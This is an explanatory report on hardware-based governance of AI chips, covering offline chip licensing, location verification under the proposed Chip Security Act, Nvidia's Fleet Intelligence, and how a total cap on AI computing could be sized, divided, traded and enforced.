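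The added parts could still create new risks. A hacker who could trigger a chip's self-destruct mechanism, or make its meters disagree so that it canceled its own allowance, might disable chips much faster than any issuer could. The flexHEG designers plan to prevent remote access to the self-destruct mechanism, which would reduce the first risk.

Reber's medical and traffic examples are also less of a problem for licensing than they appear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes enforcement only on specialized AI chips, not on personal devices. A chip inside a scanner wouldn't need a license if the rules covered only data-center accelerators. But hospitals increasingly depend on services that run in data centers, and refusing to license a cloud company's chips would affect all of its customers.

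A foreign government may also suspect that the designer has hidden a weakness in the license check. The report mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If publishing the flexHEG design didn't settle such doubts, experts from both sides could design the parts together and justify every choice to one another.

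Each bloc could instead supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock down if their results differed. This would guard against a processor that secretly accepts forged licenses. It would do much less to reassure a country that fears a shutdown, because an accidental or deliberate fault in either processor could stop the chip.

The political objection remains even if the design is perfect. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that puts the power to disable chips in one place, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share that power. If the country where the chips operate was one of the issuers, the any-one rule would remove most of its fear of foreign issuers refusing to renew licenses, but its rivals could then no longer stop its chips.

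Licensing rules might differ according to how a chip is used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a veto over chips used for AI research and development, and fixed rules for chips that run hospitals, banks and other essential services. Each side could then block the other's AI research but not its essential services. This would work only if owners couldn't secretly use the essential-service chips for research.

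### The power to refuse

A government can abuse licensing within its own country. It might refuse a renewal to a company that had criticized it, or approve a friendly company's application faster. Because each license is for one chip, the issuer can single out an owner, which a rule applied equally to all chips wouldn't allow. Joint signing protects against this if the other issuers are independent and willing to sign.

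*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes limiting such schemes to genuine threats to international security, and suggests that states write this limit into their laws or constitutions. Courts could also help, but only if they acted before the chips stopped. An owner with weekly licenses and no reserve would have at most seven days to win an appeal. The issuer could grant temporary licenses during the appeal, but this would let a guilty owner continue to work.

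The flexHEG designers also propose a baseline of computing that no issuer can take away. The chip might always work in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, or always run certain models that authorities had approved as safe. An owner who lost a license could then still provide many ordinary services. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the baseline to a bill of rights and raises the possibility that most chips used for inference would need no license.

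A baseline exemption from licensing would be hard to tighten later, because the issuer couldn't reliably make owners install a stricter version. If a model turned out to be dangerous years after its approval, chips could keep running it. The exemption would also weaken any attempt to slow automated research, because AI agents could keep running on an approved model and do many of their experiments on a small cluster.

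## Does any chip or law already work this way?

No chip on the market is known to stop when a metered license runs out, and no US law requires chips to do so. But companies have sold chips with some of the necessary parts, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring exporters to keep track of AI chips abroad.

### Paying to unlock a processor

The closest precedent for the license was Intel On Demand, which Intel introduced in 2023 with a new generation of server processors. Some of them shipped with built-in accelerators, such as circuits for encrypting and compressing data, switched off. A customer who paid for an accelerator received a signed file made for that one processor, loaded it and restarted the machine. The processor checked the signature and turned the accelerator on.

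The program also had a rudimentary meter. The processor could produce a record of how much the customer had used the extra features, and Intel described a pay-by-use plan. But the basic purchase was permanent and needed no renewal, so Intel couldn't shut off an unlocked accelerator by declining to sign another file.

On Demand shows that a large manufacturer can build chip-specific signed permissions into ordinary commercial processors. It is much weaker evidence that such permissions are secure. No successful public attack is known, but few people had a reason to try one. Breaking the check would only have given someone a faster way to compress files, and customers who disliked the scheme could decline to pay and still use the rest of the processor normally. Intel appears to have abandoned the program by late 2025.

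### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia released a card that looked for signs of the calculation used to mine Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and cut mining speed by about half when it found them. The limit had to withstand owners who badly wanted to remove it. According to Nvidia, the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card from the owner's computer) checked one another to prevent this.

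Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver without the limit. The driver was genuine, so the card accepted it, and copies kept circulating after Nvidia withdrew it. Programmers also found ways to mine without triggering the full slowdown. At first they recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022, about 15 months after the launch, they recovered all of it on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

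The card had only one of the three parts of offline licensing, throttling, and it was triggered by a detector rather than an expired license or a meter. The accidental driver shows a risk that licensing would share, which is that a manufacturer can mistakenly release signed software without the check. The programmers' success matters a great deal for any rule that would restrict AI research and leave other uses alone, but less for a simple license, which doesn't need to recognize the work.

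The card was a consumer product, and Nvidia could protect a data-center chip better. But the miners and programmers who defeated the limit for profit had far less money and equipment than a state has.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, deals with where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a House version that month. Before exporting chips, manufacturers would have to include technology to verify the chips' location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

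The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would also require a company to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security if it received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Attempts to fool the location check would count as tampering. These duties would not limit what a chip can compute, and the news site Infobae points out that the law would not let officials disable a diverted chip.

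A company might even comply without changing the chip. The original Chip Security Act required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms within 180 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), a proposed replacement text, allowed a year and changed the wording to "secured by". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reads it as allowing any feasible method, potentially including on-site inspections. The news site Infobae also lists sworn statements from companies as a possible method.

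The bill's second phase could bring it closer to licensing. PRIA's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the House bill, says the Commerce Department would have a year to study further mechanisms, including how well they resist tampering and what it would cost to circumvent them at scale. The department could then require them within two years of finishing the study. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says these mechanisms could include throttling. If the bill became law in December 2026 with this timetable, such a requirement could take effect as late as the end of 2029.

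CSIS also says the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The prohibition wouldn't necessarily rule out licensing, but a regulator would probably have to give the owner a hearing before refusing a renewal.

As of early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chip exports, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had also agreed. Her unnamed sources said the three measures had changed little and expected the combined text within days, but Congress had not yet released it. The House had passed its own version of the defense bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but both chambers still had to approve the final version.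 Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law.

Eastland describes the expected requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than a location check built into the chip, depending on who does the monitoring.

### How a chip can show where it is

GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data center and are easy to fake. Supporters of the bill mostly favor timing a chip's reply instead. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains that a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick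 reply proves that the chip is near the server.

Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets the chip's reply five milliseconds after sending it a message. Light travels at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip must be within 750 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The measurement doesn't show the chip's exact address or what the chip is computing.

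Critics cited by CSIS say owners could fool such tests with proxies or artificial delays. Adding a delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A proxy in Malaysia could relay the message to a chip in Shenzhen, but the reply would arrive too late unless the proxy had the chip's secret key and could answer for it. The method therefore depends heavily on how well the chip protects that key.

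A chip that doesn't respond is a more serious problem. CSIS points out that AI chips have no network connection of their own, that some data centers stay offline for security, and that large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once. If 400 chips in a shipment of 10,000 don't respond, they might be spares or they might have been smuggled to Shanghai, and an inspector would have to visit to find out.

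The cost appears modest. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million. The firmware and server figures match IAPS estimates that Transformer reports, so they are not independent confirmation. They also exclude the cost of staff to investigate suspicious results. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that this kind of signaling system was the cheapest available way to check location, according to Infobae's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. That finding doesn't cover the cost of licensing.

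### From "potentially infeasible" to compulsory

The chip industry has opposed compulsory tracking. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the tracking bill's "burdensome" requirements, Transformer reports. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

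In reply to one such letter, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The trade groups also wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale before any law required it. The Fund called this a catch-22, because nobody could produce that proof without first deploying the technology widely.

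Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia also led an effort, with White House support, to remove a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. The act would have required manufacturers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

In private, Nvidia was apparently more confident about tracking. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes the interview, says the representatives never put this in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. This is one supporter's memory of private conversations, but Nvidia's next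 step made it more believable.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require one group of its customers, AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States (known as neoclouds), to use a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. Congress was about to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how Nvidia chips had reached China. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and didn't explain exactly how audits would verify location.

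NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025 as optional software for managing large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to a website that shows where the chips are, how busy they are and whether any are overheating. In its original announcement, NVIDIA said the software can't change how a chip is configured or operates. The version made generally available in May 2026 also includes attestation, which lets a customer show that the chips are genuine. TecnoAndroid reports that attestation works for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for the H100's generation.

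Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a real deployment, but a single developer may link that many chips in one cluster. Reports also differ on who receives the data. Nvidia says the readings go to a portal it hosts, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying the tool doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia. Both could be true if Nvidia stores the readings but only the customer can open them, in which case an auditor would depend on the customer's cooperation.

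The same newspaper describes a case that shows what the tool might miss. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped servers with Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, and that these were the servers reportedly found in Shanghai. If the customer had installed Fleet Intelligence, the servers would have either disappeared from the tool's records or begun to report from China. A smuggler would uninstall the program before moving them. An auditor might ask about the missing servers, but they would keep working in Shanghai.

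The requirement has more influence over companies that want to keep buying. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Dylan Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new export rules would delay honest customers, but said his company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped it get approval. Petrie had expected that wanting to make future purchases would give companies the same kind of incentive to install his licensing firmware.

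### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips

Foster, who worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips before he entered Congress, has wanted rules that go beyond location tracking since 2025. He told Reuters that year about a bill that would direct regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for preventing a chip from starting if it wasn't properly licensed under export controls. The chip would need some way to check that its export authorization was valid, such as a signed file. The House version of the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, kept the tracking but left out the provision to stop unlicensed chips from starting.

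In November 2026, he returned to the idea. According to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review interview, he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. There is no bill text yet, and "connecting" could mean starting up or joining a network. If it means joining a network, an unlicensed chip might still be able to work alone.

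Either version would have a license and a way to stop the chip, but the reports mention no meter. If the chip checks a permanent license when it starts, the scheme resembles Intel On Demand, except that it would lock the whole processor. A smuggler who obtained the license before diverting the chip could use the chip indefinitely. If the license expires but the chip checks it only at startup, an owner could keep a server running for months to avoid the next check. The law could reliably end a chip's use only if it required repeated checks and renewals, as the 2024 proposals do.

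### From location to computation

This table compares each system with the three parts of offline licensing.

| System | License checked by the chip | Meter | Throttling | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel On Demand | Yes, normally permanent | A record of use for some features | Unpaid features stay off | Apparently discontinued |
| Nvidia's mining limit | No | No | Yes, when it detects mining | Defeated, then made obsolete |
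| Chip Security Act | No | No | No, though a later study could recommend it | Awaiting passage with the defense bill |
| Fleet Intelligence | No | Reports how busy chips are, but sets no limit | No | In use; required for some foreign cloud companies |
| Foster's planned bill | Yes | None reported | Unlicensed chips could not connect | Announced for 2027 |

A location check and a license can both use a secret key in the chip and a fresh random number, but offline licensing also needs a meter and throttling that the owner can't defeat. Nvidia's reported confidence about tracking is therefore little evidence that it could deliver a secure license.

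Location checks and licenses also differ in what happens when communication fails. A smuggled chip that never responds to a location request keeps running at full speed, and officials have to find it. A licensed chip stops wherever it is if it receives no renewal, and its owner has to explain why it should run again. This makes licensing much stronger against smugglers, but also much more dangerous when it fails. A mistake in a location check produces a false report that somebody can investigate, while a mistake in a license check could stop a data center, so manufacturers would need to test license checks far more thoroughly.

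Controlling how much computing a chip does also requires measuring its use and comparing it with an allowance. Fleet Intelligence already shows how busy a chip is, but it relies on software on the customer's own servers, and nothing checks the readings against an allowance.

A quota would also have to cover chips that the Chip Security Act leaves out. The Act is meant to prevent smuggling, so it applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not to chips that an American laboratory buys and uses at home. A government that wanted to slow AI research through a quota would have to include its own leading laboratories, and none of these measures would give it a count of the operations those laboratories run.

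The closest thing to a quota in US law is a cap on how much computing Chinese firms may rent. The Commerce Department issued it in November 2026, in a rule that also requires export authorization for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that cloud rentals had supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing. The rented chips could pass every location check, because they were where their owners said they were. The cap applies to the customer, and a cloud company can enforce it because it knows which customer is using each chip and can end the rental. A license built into the chip would instead count the work of all its users together. ChinaTalk also warns that Chinese firms might rent in Northern Virginia instead of Malaysia, because the rule does not apply inside the US.

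## How would a total limit on operations be set and divided?

The US limit on rented computing covers one group of customers. A total cap would cover every holder in a scheme, so the regulator would first have to work out how much their chips can do. Consider a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. The chip spends part of its time waiting for data or standing idle, so suppose it averages 40 percent of its peak. A year has about 31.6 million seconds:

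**10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²² operations a year**

This amount is one chip-year. A fleet of 100,000 such chips does about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day, and reaches 10²⁶ in about 29 days. If better software raised the average to 60 percent of peak, the fleet would reach 10²⁶ in 19 days.

### From the cap to the chip

Suppose the chip holders in a scheme now use 150,000 chip-years annually, and the governments set a total cap of 120,000, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The regulator divides this into quotas, and a laboratory with 100,000 chips gets 80,000 chip-years. Each of its chips can then perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per week if the quota is spread evenly over the chips and the weeks of the year. At its usual pace, a chip would use this up in 5.6 days and then stop until the following week.

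The laboratory would probably rather run 80,000 chips all week and switch off the other 20,000. The issuer can agree to this as long as the allowances it grants each holder add up to no more than that holder's quota, and all the quotas add up to no more than the total cap.

A quota should cover a year, or at least several months, even if each license lasts only a week. A training run on all 100,000 chips uses about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations a week, which is more than one fifty-second of the annual quota. But a run of 10²⁶ operations uses only 10 percent of the annual quota. The issuer could grant full weekly licenses during the run and subtract them from the year's total, and the laboratory would have to use fewer operations later in the year.

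The regulator also has to subtract the work it can't license from the total limit. If older chips without meters do 10,000 chip-years of work annually, a limit of 120,000 leaves 110,000 for quotas.

### A threshold for one run leaves the total open

The EU and the US have both set thresholds for single models. Under the EU AI Act, a developer who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations has extra duties, which Ansari lists as assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The US order, since revoked, required only that developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Developers could exceed either threshold, and regulators relied on the developers' own figures.

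Neither law limits how many models a developer may train. In a year, the 100,000-chip fleet could complete about 126 runs, each just below the European threshold. The thresholds also don't cover the use of a finished model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) assumes that an average chatbot query takes 8 × 10¹⁴ operations and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. On those assumptions, these queries alone take about 7.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, about seven times the American threshold. The present figure is probably much higher, because the prompt count dates from 2025 and the estimate leaves out the longer answers of models that reason step by step.

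Proposals for international agreements often go further and would ban runs above a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. One would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵ and the other two above 10²⁷. The example fleet would reach the lowest limit in seven hours and the highest in 289 days. The 10²⁵ limit is from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but that paper gives the figure as an example from other proposals, in which exceeding it leads to closer scrutiny.

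Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the limit of 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until people can do so safely. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. It would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations but still allow people to use them.

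Scher and colleagues close some of the gaps a threshold leaves. They count operations at their 16-bit equivalent or at their actual number, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit numbers. They also count a large search for the best training settings as a training run if it changes the model's internal numbers. But these thresholds don't limit the total. The example fleet could do 126,000 runs of 10²² operations in a year without needing approval for any of them.

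For this reason, the draft relies on a separate ban on research that leads toward superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved runs use only methods on an agreed list. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training. They write that if somebody had already built an AI system that could do much of the work of AI development, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures.

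Some proposals also limit speed. Two of the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban computing above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. The higher figure is the combined peak of 100,000 example chips. A speed limit on one cluster restricts how much that cluster can do in a year, including inference, but a company could avoid the limit by building a second cluster unless the rule covered everything it owned.

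### Two proposals that come closer

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* connects quotas directly to offline licensing, but its account of licensing leaves their size and division to the regulator or treaty body that would issue the licenses. It also warns that a limit on each chip doesn't stop a developer from splitting a large run into smaller ones, and suggests central license servers as one way to catch this.

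AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026 better known as Plan A, describes a fuller scheme. The forecasters who wrote it call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. The two countries also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together.

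Plan A adds a market in computing. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the plan, explain that countries hold growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade, which caps total computing and lets holders buy and sell permits under that cap. The proceeds fund a dividend to citizens, which in the scenario rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These figures depend on a forecast of explosive economic growth, so they don't indicate what a permit would sell for today.

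The plan is a useful example because governments would choose and revise the total under it, rather than only limit the size of a single training run. But it is a story about what wise governments might do, and no government has adopted it.

### How large should the total be?

The legal thresholds are a poor basis for a total cap because legislators chose them to identify individual models that deserved attention. A worldwide cap of 10²⁶ operations a year would allow less than one month of work by a single 100,000-chip fleet. The thresholds become outdated quickly even for their original purpose, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

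A regulator could instead start from present use. The advantage is that meters can measure it, but the choice of base year matters a lot. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, as the total for Nvidia's chips has, a cap based on last year's use would force holders to cut their work by more than half. A cap based on next year's expected use would require no cuts this year.

Holders could also inflate their recorded use. If governments announced that next year's use would determine each quota, a laboratory could run useless calculations on idle chips, raise its average use from 40 to 60 percent of peak and claim a quota 50 percent larger. Basing quotas on use before the announcement would prevent this, but many chips would not have had meters then, so the regulator would have to rely on electricity bills, cloud invoices and the holders' own reports.

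The third possible basis for the limit is a judgment about danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and chose a low limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic. Training two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, had already taken four or five times as much computing as the draft would allow. Other writers have reached very different figures. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), suggested starting with a ban above 10²⁴ operations, while the proposal listed under Miotti's name in *How to Catch a GPU* bans runs only above 10²⁷.

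*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that set more than one limit. In one, by Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could develop models using more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Such an arrangement requires judging who can be trusted with a model as well as its size.

A total cap based on danger would be even harder to set than a threshold based on danger. The regulator would have to estimate how quickly AI systems could improve AI with a given amount of computing, and that estimate would change as algorithms improved. Current use is probably the only practical starting point. The regulator would then raise, keep or lower the cap according to its judgment of the danger.

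Plan A's limit on growth offers a way to combine the two. If the total cap doubled every year, a cap of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations would rise eightfold in three years, to 1.2 × 10²⁸. Nvidia's installed computing would grow twelvefold over the same period if its trend continued. Such a cap would slow growth without requiring anyone to switch off a chip, but a government that considered the present pace too dangerous would want a much lower limit.

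### Dividing 120,000 chip-years

Few researchers have worked out how to share a cap on AI computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists purposes that an allocation could serve, such as favoring beneficial uses, spreading AI development across and within countries, or changing the overall pace of progress. Bornstein and Bedi go into more detail and borrow their methods from emissions trading, in which a government limits total pollution and companies hold permits for their shares. They aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete, so not all of their conclusions apply to a cap meant for safety.

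An invented example shows how much the method of dividing a cap matters. Four holders together use 150,000 chip-years annually, but the cap is 120,000. One of them, a laboratory, uses 60,000 chip-years to serve customers and 40,000 for training and research. The example assumes an auction price of $5,000 per chip-year.

| Chip-years per year | Laboratory | Cloud provider | University | Hospital |
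|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | 100,000 | 48,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Quotas based on past use | 80,000 | 38,400 | 1,440 | 160 |
| Equal shares | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Auction | 82,000 | 37,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Past use, followed by trading | 82,000 | 37,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Approval by purpose | 70,000 | 48,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

Basing quotas on past use, known in emissions trading as grandfathering, cuts everybody's use by 20 percent. It is simple and disrupts holders less than the alternatives, so it would probably be the easiest to negotiate. But it treats a hospital's scans the same as a laboratory's experiments, and a company founded after the base year would get nothing. Holders who economized before the base year would also get less than those who wasted computing.

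Equal shares would work badly in this example, giving the hospital 150 times what it needs and cutting the laboratory's computing by 70 percent. Without trading, the holders could use only 62,000 of the 120,000 chip-years. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away. Two rival states might find equal shares more attractive, because otherwise one would have to accept a permanently smaller share.

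An auction requires no records of past use, and it lets newcomers in. At $5,000 per chip-year, the government would collect $600 million. The hospital would pay $1 million to continue as before, while the university, which has little money for permits, would give up more than half of its work. Bornstein and Bedi expect the cost to cause "AI leakage", in which developers move to countries without a cap, so they would hand out permits for free. This danger would be smaller if every country with advanced chips joined the scheme.

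### What trading changes

Holders could trade their permits. Suppose each first receives a free quota based on past use. The university sells 640 chip-years for $3.2 million, and the cloud provider sells 1,400. The hospital buys the 40 it lacks for $200,000, and the laboratory buys 2,000. Each ends up with the same amount of computing as after the auction, but the university receives $3.2 million instead of paying $4 million.

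Bornstein and Bedi's mathematical model gives the same result. A company chooses the number of operations, *x*, that best balances performance against cost:

**x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))**

Here *a* is the cost of running one operation, *b* is the price of a permit for it, and *k* describes how performance responds to more computing. The size of the company's free quota does not appear in the formula. A company with a large quota gives up the sale price of every permit it uses, so it cuts back as much as a company that has to buy permits. If *k* is 1, the permit price must be three times the running cost to halve the company's computing.

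The model does not account for holders who are short of money. A university with a free quota might keep running experiments it could never have bought permits for. Bornstein and Bedi also assume that permits have a price above zero. If the cap exceeded total demand, permits would be worthless and the scheme would change nothing.

Under the method Bornstein and Bedi prefer, the regulator would set a company's number of permits by multiplying its output by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. For a steel company, output would be tons of steel and the benchmark would be emissions per ton. For AI, they propose operations as the output and energy per operation as the benchmark. A company that did more operations would then receive more permits, so the method wouldn't hold the total steady unless the regulator reduced every company's share to fit.

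Permits for energy would also let an owner with better chips do more work. If the benchmark were 90 percent of the average energy per operation and a company needed only 80 percent of that average, its permits would cover 12.5 percent more operations than the company performed before. That rewards efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi want, but a regulator trying to limit AI research would be rewarding the companies that could do the most research.

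Trading raises a more basic problem for such a regulator, because an operation in an automated laboratory may carry a very different risk from one in a hospital. A government can ignore who buys a carbon permit, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever factory emits it. In the example, computing moves from the university and the cloud provider to the laboratory because the laboratory can pay more. If automated research became very profitable, permits in a free market would go to it first.

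A tax on each operation would affect companies much as a permit price does, and the two are interchangeable in Bornstein and Bedi's formula. But a government that sets a tax can't be sure how much computing companies will do, and a laboratory that expects to win a race may pay almost any tax. A cap fixes the total amount of computing and lets the permit price change, so it is the better choice if that total is what makes AI dangerous.

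### Approval by purpose

The regulator could instead decide which work deserves computing. In the last row of the table, the regulator takes all 30,000 chip-years from the laboratory's research and makes no cuts to the hospital, the university, the cloud provider or the laboratory's customers. Computing for the laboratory's research falls from 40,000 chip-years to 10,000, a cut of 75 percent, although total computing falls by only 20 percent.

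A neutral quota could have the opposite effect. With 80,000 chip-years to use as it liked, the laboratory could keep its research at 40,000 and serve fewer customers. It might not want to, because customers bring in money, but only a quota below 40,000 would force it to reduce research. A government therefore can't rely on a small cut in everyone's total to slow research slightly.

Separate limits on research and service are hard to enforce because the meters count both in the same way. One answer is to give each its own chips and quota, and have inspectors check that only customers' requests reach the service chips. The laboratory could still run its own research agents through the public service. If 5 percent of the work on the service chips were secretly research, that would add 3,000 chip-years to a research quota of 10,000, an increase of 30 percent.

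The boundary also depends on the regulator's aim. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only consumer inference, because they fear that a limit on development would damage advanced research. Their rule would require permits for a chatbot answering a patient's question but not for an AI agent running experiments inside the laboratory. A government concerned about automated research would need nearly the opposite rule.

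Purpose-based approval also takes time and judgment. Officials would have to decide whether a university project on more efficient training was basic science or a step toward faster AI development. A hospital is an easier case, because its 200 chip-years are 0.13 percent of present use and the regulator could exempt it with little effect on the total.

However, the regulator couldn't exempt everyone below that size without checking who they were, because a laboratory with 100,000 chips could split them among 500 subsidiaries with 200 each. Scher and colleagues would exempt groups of up to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years at 40 percent of peak to reach the 10²⁴ limit. To make splitting harder, they would count chips as one group if the chips are in the same place, have fast connections, or work together on one job.

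Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A would consider tradable permits for consumer chips if production headed toward about twice its current level. The alternative would be to redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

### Customers who change by the hour

Rented computing could count toward either the cloud provider's quota or the customer's. If it all counted toward the provider's, a laboratory that had used up its own quota could rent more computing. Counting it toward each customer's quota would require more than the chip's meter, because one chip may serve several customers in a day.

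Suppose a laboratory rents a chip for ten hours, a university for six and a hospital for two. If the chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, the meter records 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations for the day but not who ordered them. The provider knows who did because it bills each customer. Ansari says providers already record the type of accelerator and the hours each customer uses, and rates this as the most readily available way to monitor computing.

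Hours are only a rough guide to operations. The laboratory's software might reach 60 percent of the chip's peak speed and the hospital's only 10 percent, so each hour the laboratory uses should count six times as much against its quota. The provider could count each customer's operations by reading the meter whenever one customer leaves and the next arrives. The readings for all the customers should add up to the chip's total, which would prevent the provider from hiding work, though it could still attribute the laboratory's work to the university.

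Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning when the customer reaches some fraction of a regulatory threshold. The providers wouldn't need to look at the customer's code or data. Under a quota, the provider could warn a customer at 80 percent of the limit and end the rental at 100 percent.

The accounts would have to cover more than one provider, because a laboratory that rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers looks like a medium-sized customer to each of them. To catch this, a regulator would need a shared ledger and reliable checks on who owns each customer, since a laboratory could also rent through shell companies. Small customers could draw on a general quota held by the provider, so that a student who needed a chip for an hour wouldn't have to apply to a regulator.

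Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary within one country. Rival states may have no intermediary they would all trust with such a detailed view of their AI work. A treaty could instead cap each country's total operations and let the country divide them among its own customers. Other countries would then need to trust only the chips' meters, but they would have no say in whether the computing went to hospitals or research.

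### Saved quotas and emergencies

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused permits for later years, as emissions schemes do. This helps a university that needs most of its computing just before a project ends. Saving is more dangerous under a safety cap, because a laboratory could save permits for three years and then use them all in one burst of research. A laboratory that put aside 20 percent of its 80,000 chip-years each year would have an extra 48,000 in the fourth.

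The laboratory would also need enough chips to use its saved quota. Its 100,000 chips can do only 100,000 chip-years of work a year at their usual pace, so it could use at most 20,000 chip-years of savings on top of its annual quota. It could use the rest faster by running its chips harder or renting from a cloud provider. The regulator could reduce the danger by limiting how much a holder may use in any month, or by making saved quotas expire after a year.

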